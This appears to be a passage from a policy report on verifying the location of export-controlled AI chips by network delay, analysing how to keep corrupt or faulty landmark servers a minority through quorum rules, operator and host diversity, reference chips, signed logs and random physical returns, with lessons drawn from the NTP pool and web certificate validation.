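No published study since 2024 appears to have independently tested BFT-PoLoc or VerLoc against landmarks that report false information. *GPoS* (2025), which proposes weighting blockchain participants' influence by location, cites both systems but takes those locations as given. Ider and Laurent improved the accuracy of delay-based estimates in 2025, but they treat the cloud company, not the landmarks, as the adversary. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described location checks for AI chips as relying on "trusted landmark servers".

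Alpay and Alpay did the closest recent work on actual AI processors. They removed their one impossible reading by keeping the largest consistent group of landmarks. In another run, they used 167 landmarks to place an older V100 processor within 270 km of its declared site. They caution that enforcement would need honest landmarks nearby.

Looking for the largest consistent group of readings works well against an obvious mistake, but it has the same flaw as the program that missed the train. In the earlier example of a chip in Shanghai and a bad landmark in Osaka, the readings from Osaka, Seoul and Taipei may all be consistent with Tokyo, while only the honest readings from Seoul and Taipei are consistent with Shanghai. The software would choose Tokyo and discard no readings, whereas the quorum rule would flag the chip.

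## How can bad landmarks be kept to a minority?

A quorum rule works only while the number of bad landmarks stays within its limit. Using nine landmarks instead of one adds no safety if the same password, employee or court order can corrupt them all.

### The same nine landmarks under one, three or nine operators

Suppose nine landmarks are close enough to confirm a chip's location, and the regulator requires five confirmations. Each landmark has a 5% chance of being bad. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rate. If the landmarks go bad independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them are bad is:

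C(9, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(9 − *k*)

C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* landmarks from nine. Adding the results for five to nine bad landmarks gives about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

If three operators run three landmarks each, and all of an operator's landmarks go bad together, two bad operators are enough for a bad majority. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of going bad, the chance of a bad majority is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. That is more than 200 times the chance when nine landmarks each go bad independently with the same 5% probability. If one operator runs all nine, the chance is 5%.

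The average number of bad landmarks is the same in all three cases, slightly under 0.5, so a regulator who knew only that 95% of landmarks were honest could not tell the safest arrangement from the most dangerous.

Splitting the landmarks unevenly can remove the benefit of having several operators. If one company runs five of the nine landmarks, the risk is at least 5%, however many companies share the other four. So no operator should run enough landmarks near any one site to meet the quorum alone.

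Anything all the operators share also sets a minimum level of risk. If nine separate operators install the same timing program, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it, the risk of a bad majority rises from 0.003% to about 1%. Recruiting a tenth operator who uses the same program would hardly change that.

### What the landmarks should not share

Landmarks can have six important things in common.

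| Shared feature | How one failure could affect them all | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A bribed administrator changes every reading | Use companies with different staff and owners |
| Data centre | One technician can reach every rack | Use buildings with different owners |
| Network | One fault or attacker delays every reply | Use different internet providers and cable routes |
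| Software | One flaw or corrupt update affects every server | Use programs from different developers, or install updates in stages |
| Key custody | One stolen master key lets an attacker register false landmarks | Let operators create their own keys, and require two organisations to approve each registration |
| Jurisdiction | One government gives orders to every operator | Use landmarks and parent companies in different countries |

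Landmarks that are separate in one respect can still be connected in another. For example, if three operators rent virtual servers from the same cloud company, that company may control all their clocks. The regulator therefore needs to know which companies each operator relies on.

Network diversity matters less than other kinds of diversity for preventing false acceptances, because an attacker on the network can only delay a chip's reply. It matters more for preventing false alarms. Software is probably the hardest to diversify, since few organisations would pay for two programs to do the same timing job. Installing each update on one operator's landmarks a week before the others would be cheaper, and would give the regulator time to notice a change in the readings.

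### Hidden dependencies in the public time pool

Many computers set their clocks by asking servers in the Network Time Protocol (NTP) Pool, which consists of thousands of volunteer-run machines. A computer compares several servers' answers and discards the outliers, so one bad server should do little harm. Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira investigated how many bad servers an attacker would need in *A Devil of a Time* (2021).

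Most of these servers get their own time from other servers. The team first identified about 99% of the pool by requesting server addresses every two minutes for more than a week. From July to September 2019 and again in July 2020, they queried each server eight times an hour for its current time source and built up a list of each server's sources.

In Europe, 50 servers made up more than half the observed sources for roughly 40% of the pool's 2,810 servers. Someone who controlled those 50, less than 2% of the total, could therefore have influenced the time at far more servers. In North America, 44 servers made up more than half the observed sources for 40% of the pool's 915 servers. The true dependence may be greater, because a server reports only one source at a time and the observations may have missed some.

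A landmark measures a short interval and does not need the correct time of day, so landmarks would not inherit errors in quite this way. But they could all depend on the same calibration data, list of positions or hosting company. A regulator should map those dependencies before relying on the number of landmarks.

Perry and colleagues also found that an attacker could join the pool. Registration required an internet address and an email address, and volunteers could choose a traffic setting up to 1,000 times the default. The team calculated that in Britain or Canada, tens of new servers on the highest setting would be enough to make up most of the servers assigned to an average client. An AI chip network would presumably not accept anonymous volunteers, but it could still be vulnerable in a similar way if it gave more influence to whichever operator offered the most servers.

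To fix the pool, Perry and colleagues proposed a second list of hand-vetted servers that would not take their time from other pool servers. Each computer would occasionally compare its clock with a random sample from that list. They calculated that if the list had 200 servers, a seventh of them bad, and each sample had 12, an attacker would need 26 years on average to shift a clock by 1.1 seconds.

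Better designs do not help until people install them. In February 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, released a related method called Khronos, described in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024). More than a year later, Moura, Smaragdakis and Dittrich (2025) tested eight programs that set computers' clocks and found that the default programs in Windows, Ubuntu and macOS were all still vulnerable to attacks that shift the time. If BIS wants landmark operators to use a quorum rule, it should probably require one.

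### What web certificate companies now have to do

Companies that issue web certificates have had to solve a similar problem. Anyone who controls the traffic to a website can pass the check these companies run before issuing a certificate for it, as happened in the jabber.ru case. An attacker can gain that control by announcing a false internet route, which sends the company's request to the attacker's machine. In 2022, attackers used certificates obtained this way to steal millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency.

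False routes often affect only part of the internet, so a second check from far away may still reach the real website. In 2024, issuers and browser makers voted unanimously to make such checks compulsory, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). The text of the rule, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, sets these requirements:

- Since 15 June 2026, an issuer has had to check from at least four remote positions as well as its own. The minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026.
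- If it uses two to five remote positions, one may fail to confirm the result. If it uses six or more, two may fail.
- The positions must be at least 500 km apart, and those that confirm the result must be in the regions of at least two of the five registries that allocate internet addresses.
- One position may not reuse information that another has stored.

The last requirement prevents a false answer at one position from spreading to the others. Landmarks that generate their own random challenges, as VerLoc's servers do, have equivalent protection.

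In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues measured the benefit for Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate issuer. They simulated route attacks from 1,000 randomly chosen networks against about a million of its customers' domains. For each domain, they calculated the share of those networks from which an attacker could not have obtained a false certificate.

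| Where Let's Encrypt checks from | Remote positions that may fail | Median share of networks unable to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centre only | Not applicable | 76% |
| Three remote positions at Amazon | One | 88% |
| The same, plus two more at Amazon | One | 95% |
| The same three, plus two at another cloud company | One | 97.5% |
| The same three | None | 96.5% |
| Five remote positions at more than one cloud company | None | 99.3% |

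Two of the original three positions were in the United States and the third was in Frankfurt. Because one position was allowed to fail, the two American positions could outvote Frankfurt even when only Frankfurt had reached the real website. The three positions gave less protection than their number suggested, just as nine landmarks run by three operators do.

A rule for landmarks should require different hosts as well as distance, because distance alone does not make positions independent. On average, two Microsoft data centres had 78% of their neighbouring networks in common, and two Amazon data centres had 34%. The overlap was between 10% and 25% for data centres belonging to different companies. The certificate rule counts positions as distinct if they are 500 km apart, even if one company hosts them all.

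Let's Encrypt had a practical reason to use one cloud company, since each extra supplier would have meant separate bills and different engineering tools. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues report in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt* that the three-position system wrongly rejected about 1% of requests, and that trying again usually worked. Let's Encrypt first ran the remote checks without letting them affect decisions, and so learned which honest customers would fail. BIS could run a landmark network the same way for a few months before attaching penalties to the results.

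These percentages do not apply directly to AI chips. Cimaszewski and colleagues assume that every checking position is honest and that only the routes are under attack, whereas a bad landmark misreports its own measurement. Their finding that positions with the same host or in the same region tend to fail together still applies.

### Choosing landmarks at random

If the network chooses different landmarks for each check, a smuggler cannot know in advance which ones to corrupt. Suppose 15 landmarks can confirm a chip's location and three of them are bad. Each check uses three landmarks chosen at random and requires two confirmations. Of the 455 possible selections, 37 include at least two bad landmarks, so a smuggled chip would pass about 8% of the time. It would almost certainly fail at least once in a week of daily checks.

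Using all 15 landmarks and requiring eight confirmations would be better than sampling, because three bad landmarks could then never pass the chip on their own. Sampling makes sense for time servers because Perry and colleagues calculated that spreading requests evenly would increase the load on the smallest servers by 200 to 300 times. A landmark check takes only a few short messages, so there is little reason to leave out any landmark close enough to help.

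Random selection is still useful for deciding when to check each chip. It can also stop a corrupt central office from choosing friendly landmarks, if the office must use a public random number that outsiders can verify, as in VerLoc.

If a smuggler has an 8% chance of passing each check, and can request new checks and have the failures ignored, they would pass after about 12 attempts on average. The certificate rule allows unlimited retries, although each must start from the beginning. A landmark network should therefore start the checks itself and record every failure.

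### Keeping some landmarks undisclosed

A smuggler cannot bribe the operator of a landmark they do not know about. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) makes a similar argument for certificate checks, and describes a version of these checks that chooses its measuring points while running, so that attackers do not know where those points will be.

Hidden landmarks would not stay secret for long, because a smuggler could keep a few chips in a permitted country for several months and list every server that contacted them. The landmarks would therefore need new addresses from time to time. Each new site would need its own position check, which makes frequent moves expensive.

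The operator's staff would know about the hidden landmarks too, unless a different organisation ran them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking where those landmarks are. Using them for extra warnings would be safer than counting them towards the quorum.

### Testing landmarks with reference chips

A regulator could keep some of its own AI chips at known sites and compare the landmarks' readings with the chips' true distances. If a reference chip in Tokyo normally answers the Osaka landmark in about 9.3 ms, a change to 4 ms or 30 ms would mean that something had changed in the landmark, the chip or the network between them. This would catch a slow clock, and possibly a relocated landmark.

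Testing for false acceptances requires a different kind of reference chip, registered in one place and kept in another. The regulator could register a chip in Tokyo and install it in Singapore. Any landmark in Japan that confirmed the Tokyo location would be bad or faulty.

The tests must look like ordinary checks, because a corrupt operator would try to recognise the reference chips and report them accurately. Perry and colleagues found this weakness in the time pool, where a bad server could give the right time to the pool's monitor and the wrong time to everyone else.

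Rye and Beverly (2026) show in *Cleaning the NTP Pool* that disguised tests can work. They tested whether any time servers were collecting the internet addresses of visiting machines in order to scan those machines for weaknesses. Between February 2025 and April 2026, they queried 2,335 servers about 90 times each from a machine in the United States, using a new random address for every query. Nobody else had any reason to contact those addresses, so later traffic to one of them showed that somebody had recorded the query.

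An eavesdropper between the machine and the server might have seen the queries, so Rye and Beverly also sent some that expired before reaching the server. If somebody scanned the address from one of those, the server could not have leaked it. The tests exposed 22 servers in four groups, and the researchers are discussing with the pool how to use the method to remove such servers.

Those servers were harvesting addresses from the public, so any visitor could serve as bait. A bribed landmark, however, might falsify readings only for chips on a smuggler's list, which would include no reference chips. The network could make such a list harder to use by giving the landmark a temporary label for each chip and letting only the central system match labels to chips. The landmark would still see each chip's network address, which might identify the data centre. Reference chips are therefore useful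 for finding faults and widespread falsification, but unlikely to expose a bribed landmark that targets specific chips.

Attackers can also target the tests themselves. *Did the Shark Eat the Watchdog in the NTP Pool?* (Kwon, Song and colleagues, 2023) examines the monitor that decided which time servers could stay in the pool. A single machine in California tested thousands of servers, and an attacker who disrupted its clock or delayed its messages could get honest servers expelled. The team also found that a trial system, which averaged the scores from 13 monitors, was vulnerable to attackers who added their own monitors.

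Somebody who tampered with a reference chip could make honest landmarks look bad, and removing those landmarks might leave the bad ones in the majority. Before removing a landmark, the regulator should have evidence from several reference chips at different sites, and preferably from an inspection as well.

### Challenges from a third party

A university, an auditor or a rival chip maker could run its own landmarks and time the same chips' responses. A smuggler who wanted a false result would then have to corrupt two organisations with separate staff, servers and keys.

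The simplest response is not to answer the outsider, or to answer it slowly. This works if the outsider's reading is only advisory, but not if a chip needs the outsider's confirmation to pass. The outsider also needs landmarks near enough to give a useful bound.

The manufacturer would have to make its chips accept the outsider's challenges and give the outsider the public keys that verify the chips' signatures. Those keys are not secret, so sharing them would not help anyone impersonate a chip. Customers may be more reluctant to open their firewalls to another organisation, particularly a competitor of their supplier.

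### Signed public logs

In Sheng and colleagues' design, the landmark and the machine it times both sign their messages, so anyone can verify the result afterwards. An AI chip network could put every signed reading in a log that allows additions but not changes. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation, and an operator could not quietly delete a failed check.

A log cannot show that a reading was true, because a bad landmark would sign the false time and publish it with the rest. But if investigators later found the chip in Shenzhen, the log would identify every landmark that had placed it in Kuala Lumpur, along with the dates. A technician who falsified readings would have to worry about being caught for as long as the chip exists. That risk would deter a hostile government much less.

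Full publication would also reveal how many AI chips each company had and roughly where. Operators could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each reading, which doesn't disclose its contents, and show the reading itself only to auditors, who could use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been changed. The time pool already publishes its monitoring results, but its servers are public, so the results reveal less sensitive information.

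### Repeating the measurement

The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes comparing readings taken over hours or days and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious results. This should prevent many false alarms, since congestion usually passes. The next step would be to check other evidence, such as the route that messages take and information from the chip user's internet provider.

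Repeating measurements does little against a landmark that is always bad, because a program can falsify a thousand readings as easily as one. Repetition can even make matters worse, because the usual practice is to keep the lowest reading. If the software kept the lowest reading over a month, someone who controlled a landmark for one minute could make a smuggled chip pass for that whole month. The software should use the lowest reading only within a single short check, and require the chip to pass again at the next one.

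A smuggler could also exploit the system's tolerance by letting a chip fail checks often but never consistently. The short grace period for chips whose landmark has stopped responding should therefore also apply to chips with inconclusive results.

### Inspections and random returns

When landmarks disagree, someone eventually has to check in person. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks for continuous initial detection, video inspections for regular corroboration, and visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. Even if an inspector finds the chip where it should be, one of the landmarks may still be bad, so the inspection should also cover the landmarks on both sides of the disagreement.

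A smuggler who controls enough landmarks will make them agree, so the regulator must also inspect some chips that passed. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random returns would do this without relying on landmarks. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours.

Even a small sample can be effective. If a company has secretly sent a fifth of its chips to China and BIS asks for ten at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them is missing. If the company has diverted only 5%, the chance falls to 40%.

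The smuggler could try to fly a chip back before the deadline or send a replica. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, to make it harder to ship the chip from somewhere else, and would train staff to spot swapped serial numbers. Having the returned chip sign a challenge would expose a replica. The burden on honest owners should be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors in which about 0.45% were replaced each year.

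### What stricter rules cost

More landmarks near a site give tighter distance bounds but also give an attacker more targets. If confirmation from any one landmark is enough for a chip to pass, adding landmarks makes the check less secure. With the 5% risk per landmark used earlier, the chance that at least one is bad rises from 14% with three landmarks to 37% with nine. Extra landmarks improve security only if the check also requires more confirmations as they are added.

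Requiring more confirmations causes more false alarms. Suppose each honest landmark confirms an honest chip's location 90% of the time, and slow connections cause the other 10% of checks to fail.

| Confirmations required | Bad landmarks that still cannot pass a smuggled chip | Honest chips flagged when no landmark is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 27% |
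| 3 of 5 | 2 | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 8% |

Two extra landmarks let the regulator tolerate two bad ones with a false alarm rate of 1% instead of 27%. Where only three landmarks are in range, it has to accept either weaker protection or many investigations. The real benefit of extra landmarks would be smaller than in the table, because a slow connection at the chip's data centre delays its replies to all of them.

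The certificate rule for five remote positions is as strict as the last row. Two failed positions can block a certificate, but an attacker must fool four to obtain a false one. That is reasonable when an honest applicant can try again within minutes. It would also be reasonable for AI chips if a failed check at first led only to another check.

Better equipment can reduce false alarms without relaxing the rule. APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) describes a pilot of Server Location Verification, the three-verifier system for websites. In about 200 experiments, the system accepted no false locations and rejected 2.4% of true ones. According to the article, verifiers with enough bandwidth and processing power would reject fewer true locations. The pilot did not include dishonest verifiers.

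### What Nvidia could do alone, and what needs outsiders

Nvidia could adopt many of these measures in its own network. It could rent servers from several hosting companies, use different internet providers, stagger its software updates, repeat its measurements, install reference chips and publish fingerprints of its readings. These steps would make it harder for a hacker, a technician or a data centre to corrupt many landmarks at once.

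They would not protect the regulator from Nvidia's own managers, or from an intruder who controls its central systems. To guard against both, someone outside the company would need to hold some of the landmark keys, repeat the calculations and keep reference chips that Nvidia does not know about. BIS, not Nvidia, should also choose which chips owners must return.

An outside operator would not need a network as large as Nvidia's if its confirmation were compulsory. Suppose Nvidia and one outsider each have a 5% chance of going bad, independently, and a chip needs confirmation from both. The chance that both are bad is 0.25%, compared with 5% for Nvidia alone. But either one could then block chips that report their true location, and the chance that at least one of them is bad is almost 10%.

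A second outsider would help with that. If a chip needed confirmation from Nvidia and from either of two outsiders, there would be about a 0.5% chance that enough of the three were bad to pass a smuggled chip. The chance that enough were bad to block honest chips would be about 5%, nearly all of it due to Nvidia. Each outsider might need only one or two landmarks to cover Kuala Lumpur, but to cover Gdansk, each would need its own carefully guarded server in or beside the city.
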